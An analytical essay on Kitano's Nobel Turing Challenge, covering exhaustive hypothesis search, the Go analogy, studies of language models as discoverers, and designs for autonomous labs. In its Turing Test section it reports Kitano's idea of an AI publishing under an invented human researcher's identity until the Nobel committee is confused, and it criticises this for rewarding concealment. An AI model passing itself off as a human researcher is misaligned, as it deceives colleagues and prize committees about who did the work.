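# Kitano's 2021 Paper on the Nobel Turing Challenge

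## What did Kitano propose in 2021, and how had the proposal changed since 2016?

The Nobel Turing Challenge is a goal to build artificial intelligence systems by 2050 that do scientific research largely on their own and make discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize. Hiroaki Kitano set it out in June 2021 in the journal *npj Systems Biology and Applications*. Kitano works in systems biology, which studies how the molecules and cells of an organism behave together. According to Sony AI's *Dr. Hiroaki Kitano’s Vision Behind a New Grand Challenge* (2021), he was then chief executive of both Sony AI and Sony Computer Science Laboratories. He is also a founder of RoboCup, a robot football competition that aims for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup winners, also by 2050.

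In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, Kitano (2021) proposes building an "AI Scientist", a large collection of software and laboratory hardware. He argues for the idea but ran no experiment for the paper. The AI Scientist would come up with hypotheses, learn from experimental results and decide what to do next, whereas an ordinary automated laboratory carries out steps that people have specified. A robot that pipettes ten thousand samples from a script is automated, but it is autonomous only to the extent that it chooses the steps or the question.

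The hypotheses come from a "hypothesis space", the set of all hypotheses anyone could state about a subject. For a cell biologist, this would include "protein A activates protein B", the same claim about every other pair of proteins, and many more complicated claims. The machine would work through the space in a closed loop, testing a hypothesis and using the result to choose the next hypothesis and experiment. When Kitano wrote, he knew of only one system that had closed this loop, and it studied yeast genetics.

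### The mission and its two goals

Kitano describes the mission as developing AI Scientists that can research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". He breaks this into two goals. The first is to build a highly autonomous machine that makes discoveries continuously and at scale. This is harder than the mission as stated, which a machine could fulfill with a single prize-winning discovery.

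The second goal is for the machine to choose its research topics strategically, publish its results, and explain why a discovery matters, how the machine reached it and what its social consequences might be. Automated systems at the time were far from doing this. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, reviewed well-known cases of automated discovery. Much of the search was automated, but people still made almost all the choices about what to pursue, and in most cases an expert had defined one specific quantity for the algorithm to optimise.

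Kitano hedges the mission more than its wording suggests. He claims only that some of the discoveries AI Scientists make should reach Nobel level. The prize is a "symbolic target" that indicates the level of discovery he has in mind, and he admits that he also chose it to stir up controversy. He does not predict that AI Scientists will make all the major discoveries, or promise that a machine will eventually find everything there is to find. He contrasts his mission with David Hilbert's programme to prove the axioms of mathematics complete, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems showed to be impossible. Kitano's fairly modest claim is hard to dispute before 2050, because even a large number of trivial machine discoveries would not count against it.

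### The 2016 article

Kitano had proposed much of this five years earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, published in *AI Magazine*, Kitano (2016) called for an AI system that could make Nobel-worthy discoveries in the biomedical sciences. Much of the article criticizes how people do science. He wrote that discovery was still something like a "cottage industry" that depended on individual intuition, and that people knew it was inefficient but accepted it anyway. He wanted a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

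Kitano argued that biology produces more information than the human mind can handle. Researchers publish more than a million papers a year, and nobody can read them all. He calls this limit the information horizon, after the cosmic horizon, beyond which light never reaches us. Reading faster would not be enough, because papers also leave things out, which he calls the information gap. His example is a sentence from a yeast paper about a protein, Msn5, that exports a certain complex of two other proteins from the cell nucleus. The sentence doesn't specify where the complex goes, whether Msn5 itself is inside the nucleus, or whether every form of the complex is exported. Readers have to fill such gaps from their own knowledge, which is sometimes insufficient.

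Kitano also describes a problem with phenotyping, the sorting of biological abnormalities such as diseases into types. Doctors and biologists agree on coarse categories with convenient names, but the underlying biology varies along many dimensions at once. He cites rare diseases for which almost 40 percent of patients first received a wrong diagnosis. Cognitive bias is a closely related problem, because people reason in words, and words describe biology poorly. Finally, he describes a "minority report" problem. When a few experiments disagree with the rest, they may be mistakes or the first sign of a major discovery, and researchers have no reliable way to tell which.

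These difficulties are real, but some support the case for a machine better than others. A computer can read more papers than a person can, but it may not escape the information gap or the bias, because both are already in the text it reads. Kitano partly concedes this when he warns that papers contain errors and even fabrications, and that AI systems would have to reason in a "twilight zone". He offers robotics as part of the solution, since a connected laboratory could store every detail of every experiment, including the incomplete and erroneous data that authors leave out. He also warns that if a machine sorted diseases into extremely fine categories, doctors might not understand what each category meant.

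The rest of the 2016 argument is about search. Scientists kept asking Kitano whether a machine could have the intuition to ask the right question. He asked in return why the right question matters so much, and answered that careers are short and budgets are limited, so a scientist can pursue few wrong questions. If a computer could generate and verify the full range of logically possible hypotheses quickly enough, the skill would lose most of its value, "thereby rendering scientific intuition obsolete". He took encouragement from chess, where early AI researchers had thought brute force hopeless, but machines that searched millions of moves won. The argument depends on tests being quick and inexpensive, though. A chess program can test a move by computation alone, while testing a hypothesis in biology can require growing cells.

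### What changed by 2021

Kitano describes the change as a shift of emphasis. The 2021 paper formulates the challenge that his 2016 article gave reasons for, and it discusses the search, the machine's design and its interaction with human scientists.

| | Kitano, 2016 | Kitano, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | 2050 |
| Prize | Physiology or Medicine | A Nobel Prize, field unspecified |
| Field | Biomedicine, with other areas "later" | Biomedicine first, then chemistry and materials science, with a glance at mathematics |
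| Turing Test | A contrast to the challenge | Part of its name |
| Search | Games as an encouraging precedent | An account of how science differs from a game |
| Machine | A sketch of a closed loop and a list of ingredients | An architecture with many AI Scientists and automated laboratories |
| Human scientists | Partners in human-machine teams | Partners, overseers and possible components, as the machine's autonomy grows in stages |

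Several of the 2021 entries expand older ideas. Kitano had already described the loop in 2016 and warned that verified results might contradict the system's existing knowledge. He had also imagined an AI at the centre of a network of people and machines. He called this "advanced intelligence", adapting the name from "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team.

Kitano revised his treatment of games more substantially. In 2016 he had relied on games as a precedent without spelling out where the comparison might fail. By 2021 he grants that hypothesis space is open-ended and possibly infinite, whereas the positions on a board are finite. He also grants that scientific knowledge is often inaccurate and that checking a hypothesis may take a slow and expensive experiment, though he believes engineers can make all of these problems manageable. He now adds "sociological constraints"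 to the cognitive limits he sees in human science. His example is the ambition to model a whole biological system precisely, which would require investigating almost every molecular interaction in it. Few research groups could keep that up for years when most of the measurements would bring no major discovery.

The 2050 date was in use before the paper came out. Ross King, who led the work on the yeast system, traces the start of the challenge to a workshop in London in February 2020, and writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that Kitano formulated the goal afterwards. By October 2020 Ayodeji Coker of the Office of Naval Research Global was presenting the goal in a webinar, with the 2050 date and with "Nobel-quality" discoveries in place of an actual prize, according to the announcement in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020).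 Kitano's undated slides, *Creating the Engine of Scientific Discovery*, contain an intermediate version, in which the deadline is 2050 but the prize is still the one for medicine. Kitano gives no forecast to support the year. Since RoboCup has the same one, it is probably better to read it as a date for concentrating effort than as an estimate.

### A Turing Test for scientists

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2016 Kitano presented this test as the opposite of his goal, because it requires humanlike answers and he wanted superhuman ability. By 2021 he had included Turing's name in the title of his paper.

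Kitano has in mind a variant of the Turing test proposed by Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, which are programs that match specialists within a narrow field. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) thought that Turing's test mostly measured breadth of knowledge, and he wanted one that measured quality of reasoning. The organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, one member of the US National Academies plays against the computer, and another judges without knowing which player is which. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations or theories, as they might with a colleague. The organisers may restrict the exchange to the field's technical jargon so that skill in everyday language does not decide the result. The computer passes if the judge in at least one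 of the three fields cannot reliably identify it.

A machine could pass the Feigenbaum Test without discovering anything, and it could also fail by surpassing human scientists. Feigenbaum remarked that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to recognise because it would offer plausible and rigorous theories that no human had yet reached. Kitano wants AI Scientists to outperform the best human scientists, so by Feigenbaum's reasoning, a machine that fully achieved this goal would fail the test.

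Kitano's own version takes place in public and has no appointed judge. Kitano starts from Satoshi Nakamoto, the name behind bitcoin, whose work people took seriously although no one had met the author or knew who it was. Similarly, the developer of an AI Scientist could invent a researcher, register an ORCID iD (the identifier that links researchers to their publications), and let the machine write papers and deal with people under that name, perhaps to show off the technology or promote a product. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to tell that the researcher was a machine. Kitano would regard the challenge as practically achieved when the Nobel committee "is alerted for any confusion on potential recipients". In the slides, Kitano had set a stricter condition, that the committee give the prize to an AI without noticing.

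This is an odd criterion for success. It tests scientific quality only indirectly, since an invented scientist with mediocre results would never come to the committee's attention, and it also rewards concealment. An AI that made a great discovery openly would deceive nobody. It might still leave the committee confused about whom to honour, and it is unclear from Kitano's wording whether that would count. King has since proposed criteria based on the machine's documented contribution instead.

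Before the 2021 paper, Coley and colleagues had asked whether an autonomous system might one day report findings that readers could not tell from a human researcher's, and had mentioned Kitano's 2016 challenge as a more ambitious goal. But they warned against pressing the analogy with Turing, because automated discoveries are often different in kind from those people make by hand. A machine can search a far larger range of designs and use far more data when it plans an experiment. They borrowed Turing's point that a human would lose a race against an aeroplane, which is no reason to make aeroplanes slower. In their view, the best platforms will do what people cannot do easily or safely.

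This is hardly an objection to the 2016 article, since Kitano wrote there that machines need not make their discoveries as a human would. It has more force against the 2021 paper, which has Turing in its title. That paper does not reply directly to Coley and colleagues, but Kitano does ask in it whether the machine will be indistinguishable from a top scientist or will show patterns of discovery that differ from ours. He leaves the question open, though he seems to favor the second outcome, given how often he calls the aim an "alternative form" of science.

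The two can coexist if the machine only has to match human scientists in the quality of its work, which is how Kitano phrases it in his abstract. It could then search in ways no person would and still meet the standard. It would still need some resemblance to a person when it communicates with colleagues, because the second goal requires explanations that people can follow, and the invented scientist has to pass for a person in writing. King drops imitation altogether. His objective is discoveries that hold up under experiment, replication or formal proof, regardless of how the machine converses.

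## Why test hypotheses widely instead of picking the most promising?

Kitano starts from an idea of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, that scientists are problem solvers. On this view, much of discovery is search (going through many candidates) and optimisation (adjusting the good ones until they work well), and a machine could do both. Kitano's first example is Shinya Yamanaka's search for a way to turn ordinary body cells back into stem cells, which can develop into many other types of cell. The search began in biological databases, continued with experiments, and ended with four proteins that together produce this change. His second example is the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity, which began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and a thin film formed. Shirakawa worked out how to make the film reliably, then found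 with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger how to make such a material conduct. Kitano treats the intern's mistake as a random step that took the search outside its normal range.

Yamanaka had a clear goal of obvious medical value, so his work illustrates the approach Kitano wants to go beyond. The discovery of the plastics is closer to what Kitano has in mind, since nobody would have chosen that dose on purpose. But somebody still had to recognize that the film was interesting.

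Scientists usually test the hypotheses they expect to matter most, an approach Kitano calls value-driven. In exploration-driven search, a machine would instead test as many hypotheses as it could, to maximise its chance of making discoveries, whatever their significance. He expects that some results would be major discoveries and that others would turn out to be the groundwork for one. He also argues that exploration includes ordinary problem-solving, because a wide enough search will reach the problems scientists already care about, although this holds only if the search lasts long enough.

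Kitano's precedent is genomics. Biologists used to choose which genes to measure, until new instruments let them measure nearly all of them at once. Hypotheses are harder to test at that scale, because a claim about how two molecules interact often needs its own careful experiment. Kitano recognizes this and wants to automate those slower experiments until they match the scale of genomics.

### The analogy with Go

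Kitano's main evidence that wide search works comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from human games, then improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Kitano concludes that AlphaGo had searched only close to human play, whereas AlphaGo Zero "explores an entire state space of Go". He wants AI Scientists to widen their search in a similar way, from hypotheses close to existing knowledge to hypotheses anywhere in the space.

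AlphaGo Zero can have explored only a tiny fraction of the possible Go positions, which Kitano puts at around 10^170. It ran 1,600 simulations before each move, each simulation added about one position to its search, and no game could go past 722 moves. Even if every training game had reached that limit, the program would have searched fewer than 6 trillion (6 × 10^12) positions.

So the program had to be very selective, and Silver and colleagues explain how it chose. For each move *a* in a position *s*, it kept an average *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how good the resulting positions looked. It added a bonus *U*(*s*, *a*), roughly proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)), where *P* is the probability its neural network assigned to the move and *N* is the number of times the search had already tried it. Each simulation followed the moves with the highest *Q* + *U*. The bonus shrinks with repeated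 visits, which pushes the search towards neglected moves. The program also added some random noise so that it might try any move, but it spent most of the search on moves that looked good.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, is a similar example from chess. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for the leading program Stockfish, and didn't lose a game in their 100-game match. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to the network's ability to "focus much more selectively on the most promising variations". That selectivity looks a lot like value-driven search.

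"Unbiased" could mean free of human preferences or free of any ranking at all, and Kitano's argument depends on something close to the second meaning. The Go programs are evidence only for removing human preferences. AlphaGo Zero still ranked moves by how promising they were, but it learned the ranking from the results of its own games instead of from people.

Even those learned judgments were unreliable in some positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against KataGo, a superhuman program that learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones, a danger KataGo had apparently not learned to handle in millions of practice games.

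Kitano concedes that science differs from games such as Go in three ways: its space of hypotheses is open-ended, its descriptions are unreliable, and its tests are costly.

Kitano's remedy is to begin with hypotheses of one form. Everything that happens in an organism involves molecules interacting, so the machine could start with claims about molecular mechanisms, such as which protein acts on which. It could then combine the confirmed claims to explain diseases and other complicated processes. This makes the first difference much smaller and helps with the second, because every hypothesis has a standard form. It does little about the third, which depends on how cheaply laboratory robots can run the tests.

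The remedy also brings back a human choice, because somebody has to decide that hypotheses should take the form of molecular mechanisms, and the search will miss whatever doesn't fit. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward an automated science of the mind*: "No search procedure can discover what the representation forbids." Kitano partly accepts this. Some biological processes make sense only as the behaviour of a whole network, for instance when a small change tips it from one state into another, and he leaves hypotheses about them to a later, harder stage.

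AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules of Go, so it could work out where any sequence of moves would lead without playing a real opponent. Every game also ended in an exact score, win or loss, and took little computing time. Those scores let it replace human judgement with something better. Biologists don't know all the rules of a cell, and their experiments give noisy evidence about whether a hypothesis is true and don't measure how much it matters. The analogy between Go and science is probably strongest where a cheap and reliable test exists. Elsewhere, a machine that discards human judgement may have nothing good to replace it with.

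### The horizon problem

Kitano's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on Go, is that scientists who always pursue whatever looks most valuable may never take the unimpressive steps that lead to a major discovery. He calls this the horizon problem. Value-driven search works well when each step towards a discovery looks more important than the last, but it fails when the early results look minor, because the search stops before anyone can see where they lead.

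To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two steps worth 1 point each lead to a discovery worth 100, and the second step becomes visible only after the first. Many rival projects are worth 5 points each but lead to no further discoveries. Each step, rival project and discovery takes one test. A scientist who always picks the highest visible value will choose the rivals and earn 15 points from three tests, while one who takes the two small steps and then makes the discovery will earn 102.

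This comparison is too kind to exploration, because it assumes that the explorer picks the right small step straight away. Now add 49 dead ends, also worth 1 point each, that look exactly like the right first step. An explorer who tries the 50 in random order will need 25.5 tests on average to find the right one, and two more to reach the discovery. That earns 126.5 points in 27.5 tests. The same number of tests spent on rivals would earn 137.5. In the worst case, when the right step comes last, exploring earns 151 points in 52 tests and the rivals earn 260. (If the machine tested some rivals along the way, they would earn the same under either policy, so they don't affect the difference.)

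With these values, exploration does better on average only if there are 43 dead ends or fewer. A discovery worth 1,000 would greatly raise that limit, and a second hidden step with its own dead ends would greatly lower it. Nobody knows the real values. Kitano admits that there is no rigorous way to estimate the significance of a discovery, and that even citation counts can reflect short-term popularity.

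Cheaper tests help exploration because the same budget can cover all the promising projects and leave money for others. They don't change the comparison above, because the rivals become cheaper too. If there were only 20 rivals, a scientist with money for 72 tests could complete all of them, then all 50 small steps, and still reach the discovery. Ranking would affect only the order of the tests. The horizon problem is therefore worst when the budget runs out before the promising projects do, which is normal in human science and may remain so for machines.

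Kitano concedes that an AI Scientist "is not free from resource limitation". He names sampling hypothesis space, or testing a small part of it to learn what the rest is like, as one of the most important areas for research. He also points to chemistry, where machine learning has already helped to choose experiments. Relying on sampling is a large concession, because it means deciding which hypotheses to skip. Later in the paper he makes a more plausible proposal than testing everything, imagining two roles for AI Scientists, a Problem Solver that pursues what its funders value and an Explorer that investigates areas that seem to have little value.

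### Asking the right question

The obvious objection is that good scientists succeed by asking the right question, which no amount of testing can replace. Kitano replied in both 2016 and 2021 that people once believed something similar about chess.

More recent writers tend to agree partly with both positions. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues agree with Kitano that human intuition has left most of the space of possible models unexplored, and expect AI to search it on a superhuman scale. But they think humans will still frame the meaningful questions and recognise when a result matters. Jagadish and colleagues worry about what exhaustive search would produce, comparing it to Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which holds every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. They would add an AI critic to score how interesting the results are,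 a kind of value filter that Kitano's Explorer is supposed to work without.

Some experimental evidence comes from *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026), which tested whether two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, would find something they had no reason to expect. Each model had to discover the equation behind a set of measurements. The measured quantity rose and then levelled off as the first of three inputs increased. It declined smoothly as the second increased, except for a narrow peak covering 7 percent of that input's range. The third input had no effect.

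Cang ran 32 paired trials with the peak in a different place each time. Both models started with the same four measured conditions, all outside the peak, and then had 12 rounds. In each round a model could propose up to three equations and choose two new conditions to measure. Software fitted the equations and ranked them by a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra adjustable number. A trial counted as solved if the best final equation predicted new points to within about the measurement noise.

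| Method | Trials with a measurement inside the peak | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% (19 of 32) | 7 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 3% (1 of 32) | 0 of 32 |
| Random sampling | 82% (calculated) | Fits no equations |
| Interval bisection | 100% (32 of 32) | Fits no equations |

Interval bisection means repeatedly measuring the midpoint of the widest remaining gap. Bisection and random sampling both reached the peak more often than either model did.

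The models failed because they followed a common and reasonable rule in experimental design, which is to measure where the leading theories disagree, since a result there can tell them apart. But all the leading equations were smooth curves that made nearly the same predictions across the gap where the peak lay. They differed mostly at the low end of the second input, so the models kept measuring there. Adding a peak to an equation without any data for it only made its score worse. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreements more closely than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and did worse. Its top three equations typically differed by less than the noise in a single measurement, so its experiments could hardly distinguish them.

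Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also hurt by a simpler habit of choosing mostly whole numbers for the second input. Both models did this about four times in five. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number, but none of the 9 that fell between two whole numbers.

Cang takes the results as evidence for asking the right question, and in one sense they are, since the useful question was what happens in the gap. But the methods that most often reached the peak simply covered the range without a question to guide them, which is close to what Kitano recommends. Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman found something similar when they simulated scientific communities. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* reports that randomly chosen experiments led to better theories than experiments meant to confirm a theory, refute it or settle a disagreement.

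Wide coverage only helps a search find the anomaly, though. Cang ran 32 more trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 64, and examined the 32 that reached the peak. The model solved all 10 trials in which it measured three or more different places inside the peak, and none of the 17 in which it measured only one. It needed to notice something odd and then concentrate on it. Cang therefore recommends spreading early experiments across the gaps and focusing later ones on whatever they find. Shirakawa's work followed roughly the same pattern, with an accident followed by a long, deliberate effort.

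The experiment was also an easy case for blind coverage. Only one input determined whether a measurement fell inside the peak, and interval bisection had the advantage of using that information. If the peak had covered 7 percent of the range of each of three inputs, it would have filled about 0.03 percent of the space, and 24 random measurements would have hit it less than 1 percent of the time. Real biology has far more than three inputs. The models also worked without code or a calculator, which is not how anyone would use them in a laboratory. Cang has shown that a sensible-looking rule for choosing experiments can do worse than chance, but how often this happens in real research is still unknown.

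### Can language models generate hypotheses without bias?

Testing hypotheses widely requires a wide range of them to test. Kitano writes that deep learning and other AI methods generate hypotheses from unbiased data in an unbiased way. Language models are now the obvious way to generate hypotheses, and *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how evenly the models cover the possibilities.

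They used puzzles with many correct answers. In one, a model sees which parts of a network respond when something disturbs another part, and proposes diagrams of what causes what. In another, it sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes three-dimensional arrangements. The third asks for logical formulas that connect the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring. In each case Chen and colleagues had a complete list of the hypotheses that fit the observations, so they could measure three things:

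- **Validity:** the share of a model's proposals that fit the observations.
- **Uniqueness:** the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal.
- **Recovery:** the share of the complete list that the model found.

A model that proposes the same correct hypothesis a hundred times has perfect validity and almost no recovery.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did very well on small versions of the first two puzzles. On larger ones, with 160 possible diagrams or 125 arrangements of blocks, all their proposals were still valid, but they recovered only 58 to 79 percent of the list. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the models made only as many proposals as there were hypotheses on the list. By Chen and colleagues' formula, drawing that many times at random from the list would recover about 63 percent. To do better than random draws, the models had to keep track of what they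 had already proposed, and for the most part they didn't do this very well.

The results for logical formulas are more worrying. In the hardest version, at least 96 percent of the valid formulas from each of the seven models tested were simple, with three operations or fewer. None recovered any formula with four or five operations. Asking for more proposals didn't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues tripled the number, recovery rose by about 2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 and fell by about 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Specifying the exact complexity of each formula worked a little better. Grok 4 then found 17 percent of the complex formulas, although some other models did worse overall.

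An exploration-driven search is supposed to reach complicated hypotheses as well as simple ones, even though preferring simple ones is often good scientific practice. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. In a small real case involving six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis that fit the data.

An AI Scientist might not need a language model to generate hypotheses. Chen and colleagues could score the language models only because they had already used a computer to list every valid hypothesis. Where hypotheses have a fixed and simple form, as in Kitano's proposal to begin with molecular mechanisms, an ordinary program can list them all without favoring the simple ones. The AI Scientist would still have a very long list and no indication of where to start.

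## How would an AI Scientist be built and run?

Kitano would organise the hypotheses into a tree according to what they depend on. A claim about a biological process depends on claims about the molecules behind it, which may depend on further claims. To test a claim, the machine would work down the tree to claims it can check directly, then use the results to judge the original claim. A low-level claim can support several branches, so one experiment may help to settle more than one question.

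The hypotheses in Kitano's tree are labeled only with letters and numbers, but a real case fits the tree fairly well. Adam, the yeast system that King's group built, looked for the genes that encode certain enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Biologists knew that yeast had these enzymes but not which genes encoded them. One of Adam's hypotheses was that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine.

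### From hypothesis to experiment

Adam could not observe genes or enzymes. According to King in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, it could measure only how much light passed through a yeast culture, a sign of how well the yeast was growing. It therefore needed a second hypothesis, about growth. According to Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to deduce which nutrients should change the growth of a strain without the gene. Robots then grew that strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without the nutrient, to separate the effect of the missing gene from that of the nutrient.

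Kitano wants the machine to handle sets of hypotheses at once. The top-level set might contain the hypothesis "gene X encodes a glutaminase" for every yeast gene X. It would depend on one set of claims about whether each gene resembles a known glutaminase gene in another organism, and on another about how yeast grows without each gene. The machine would work out which data each set requires. Databases already hold the gene sequences, but robots would have to measure the growth. Finally, the machine would either select the hypotheses that had passed or score them all.

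Adam's search was much narrower. It considered only yeast genes whose sequences resembled those of known genes in other organisms, which left 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Pairing each of those enzymes with every one of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes would have produced about 78,000. Kitano credits Adam with "exhaustive verification", which is true only of the 20 hypotheses it generated. Adam also assigned each hypothesis a probability and chose experiments to minimize the expected cost of eliminating the wrong ones.

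Tests with 11 nutrients supported the hypothesis about YIL033C, but Adam's conclusion was probably wrong, or at least incomplete. The gene encodes part of a protein kinase, an enzyme that helps to regulate metabolism, and losing it could have changed the yeast's growth in the same way. Adam's model did not represent this kind of regulation, so its hypotheses did not include this alternative. Any hypothesis tree has this weakness, because predictions that come true at the bottom may support a rival claim just as strongly as the one at the top. Kitano's definition of verification allows for this, since a verified hypothesis has only survived the attempts to refute it so far.

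### Keeping conflicting evidence apart

Kitano also wants the machine to convert every published statement, except obvious errors, into a knowledge graph, a store of linked statements such as "YIL033C encodes part of a kinase". Because papers contain errors and fabrications, the statements will sometimes conflict. The machine would then split the graph into internally consistent versions, keep them all, and update its estimate of how likely each one is.

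If the graph already contained the statement about the kinase when Adam's growth results arrived, the machine could split the graph into two versions, one where the missing glutaminase explains the altered growth and another where the missing kinase part does. A later hypothesis that assumed YIL033C encodes a glutaminase would belong only to the first version. The machine would automatically reassess that hypothesis whenever the evidence for the assumption changed.

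Suppose, in an invented experiment, that the purified protein broke down glutamine, and that the kinase explained the altered growth with only some of the 11 nutrients. Both explanations would hold, but under different conditions, so the machine would merge them into one version in which the gene has both functions. Sparkes and colleagues mention some evidence that the real gene does have both. If the protein had no effect on glutamine, the machine would instead eliminate the glutaminase version.

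An argumentation module would give the reasons for these decisions. It would link each claim to the data and reasoning behind it, then look for weaknesses. The data might be fabricated or incomplete, or might not justify the interpretation. The claim might hold only under narrower conditions, or there might be a good rebuttal, such as the kinase here. The module would use these arguments and further experiments to strengthen or reject claims, and it would have to present the arguments in a form that human scientists could understand.

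This design would probably have caught Adam's mistake, because Sparkes and colleagues cite a 1990 paper on the kinase. Adam's builders relied mainly on one public database and corrected Adam's model by hand when they noticed conflicting evidence.

A larger store would be harder to manage, because thirty independent disputes with two sides each could produce more than a billion consistent versions of it. Kitano points to truth maintenance systems, programs that track which assumptions each statement depends on. These can avoid storing a full copy of every version, but the machine would still have to decide which disputes deserve an experiment. Reading the papers is also difficult. In 2022, *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* concluded that text-mining software could not yet extract all the experimental details such work requires. Language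 models have since made this easier, though King warns that they also invent references and produce invalid reasoning.

### What the laboratory would need

Kitano expects that the speed of getting from a hypothesis to a result will limit everything else, so he wants laboratories that are fast, precise and cheap to run. The first step is to connect and automate all the equipment. Laboratories would then replace it with smaller and more efficient devices, including ones that handle tiny volumes of liquid, and add AI to each process. Some experiments would use conditions far outside the usual range, such as a thousand times the normal concentration of a chemical. The software would also have to work together, and *Create an engine for scientific discovery* describes the Garuda platform from Kitano's institute as basic infrastructure for this.

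He cites several results as signs that such laboratories are feasible. The original papers mostly support something more modest.

King reports in Scientific American that 12 of Adam's 20 conclusions were new, seven were already known and one appeared wrong. His group confirmed by hand that three of the genes encode an enzyme whose gene had been unknown, but he knew of no outside group that had tried to reproduce Adam's results. Adam also broke down too often to run unattended for several weeks. In 2010, Sparkes and colleagues did not consider such robots cost-effective compared with human scientists.

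King's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs. Kitano cites its discovery that TNP-470, a compound developed to treat cancer, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) report in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* that the parasite's enzyme was about a thousand times more sensitive to TNP-470 than the human version. This laboratory result did not show that the compound could treat patients. Eve found it by ordinary screening, testing about 1,600 existing drugs and then retesting the promising ones. It did not use its learning loop, which predicts from earlier results which compounds to test next.

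In a way this supports Kitano, because testing everything worked, but Williams and colleagues built the learning loop to avoid doing that. They ran it physically for three rounds, then simulated many more with data from a library of 14,400 compounds that Eve had already screened. In one simulation, testing between a third and a half of the library best balanced the cost of testing against the cost of missing a useful compound. Eve also depended on people to define the problem, engineer the yeast for each test (about a month's work and $15,000 each) and run some of the programs between steps.

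Kitano's most striking figure is that commercial robots could already automate 86 to 89 percent of the experimental protocols in 1,628 papers. This misreads the source. Groth and Cox (2017), in *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research*, searched the papers for methods that two commercial robotic laboratories offered or planned to offer. They found that 86 to 89 percent of the papers mentioned at least one, often a very common technique such as copying DNA. The share of papers that robots could cover more fully was far smaller, and it depended heavily on which of two text-matching programs they used:

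| Methods in the paper that robots support | Papers, first program | Papers, second program |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 86% | 89% |
| At least half | 56% | 11% |
| At least three-quarters | 15% | 0.2% |
| All | 3% | Under 0.05% |

The lower figures are probably too pessimistic. The programs counted vague terms such as "observation" as methods that robots could not perform, and Groth and Cox believe even 3 percent is an underestimate. But they did not check whether robots could carry materials from one step to the next, and papers often leave out steps that trained researchers take for granted. *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory*, a 2020 review, describes their result correctly and adds that the long-predicted robotic revolution had not reached most life science laboratories.

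### How exhaustive was the cell-culture search?

Kitano also cites a robot that found good conditions for growing retinal cells from stem cells "after searching 200 million possible parameter combinations". Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2022) report in *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* that the robot physically tested 143 of these combinations in 111 days. At that rate, testing all 200 million would take more than 400,000 years.

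The robot worked in three rounds with up to 48 cultures in each. After each round, a program used the results to estimate how the conditions affected the cells, then chose new conditions that seemed likely to do better. This method, Bayesian optimisation, also tests some conditions whose effects are still uncertain. The best conditions scored 0.81 in the final comparison, 88 percent higher than the 0.43 for the starting conditions.

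The search was exhaustive only in the sense that the program could have picked any of the combinations. Kanda and colleagues had already narrowed it by choosing seven parameters, such as the concentration of one chemical and the strength of the pipetting, and a range for each. They also chose to score results by the area of the dish covered by pigmented cells, which they caution doesn't capture the full quality of the cells. The experiment is a good example of value-driven search, and its success supports Kitano's interest in sampling much more than his hope of testing everything.

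The robot experiment also shows why Kitano asks for precision. When the robot first followed the protocol people used, too few cells developed properly. Kanda and colleagues suspect that the written protocol left out some physical details of how people handle cells. A robot can at least record its own movements and repeat them exactly.

### Many machines, with people among them

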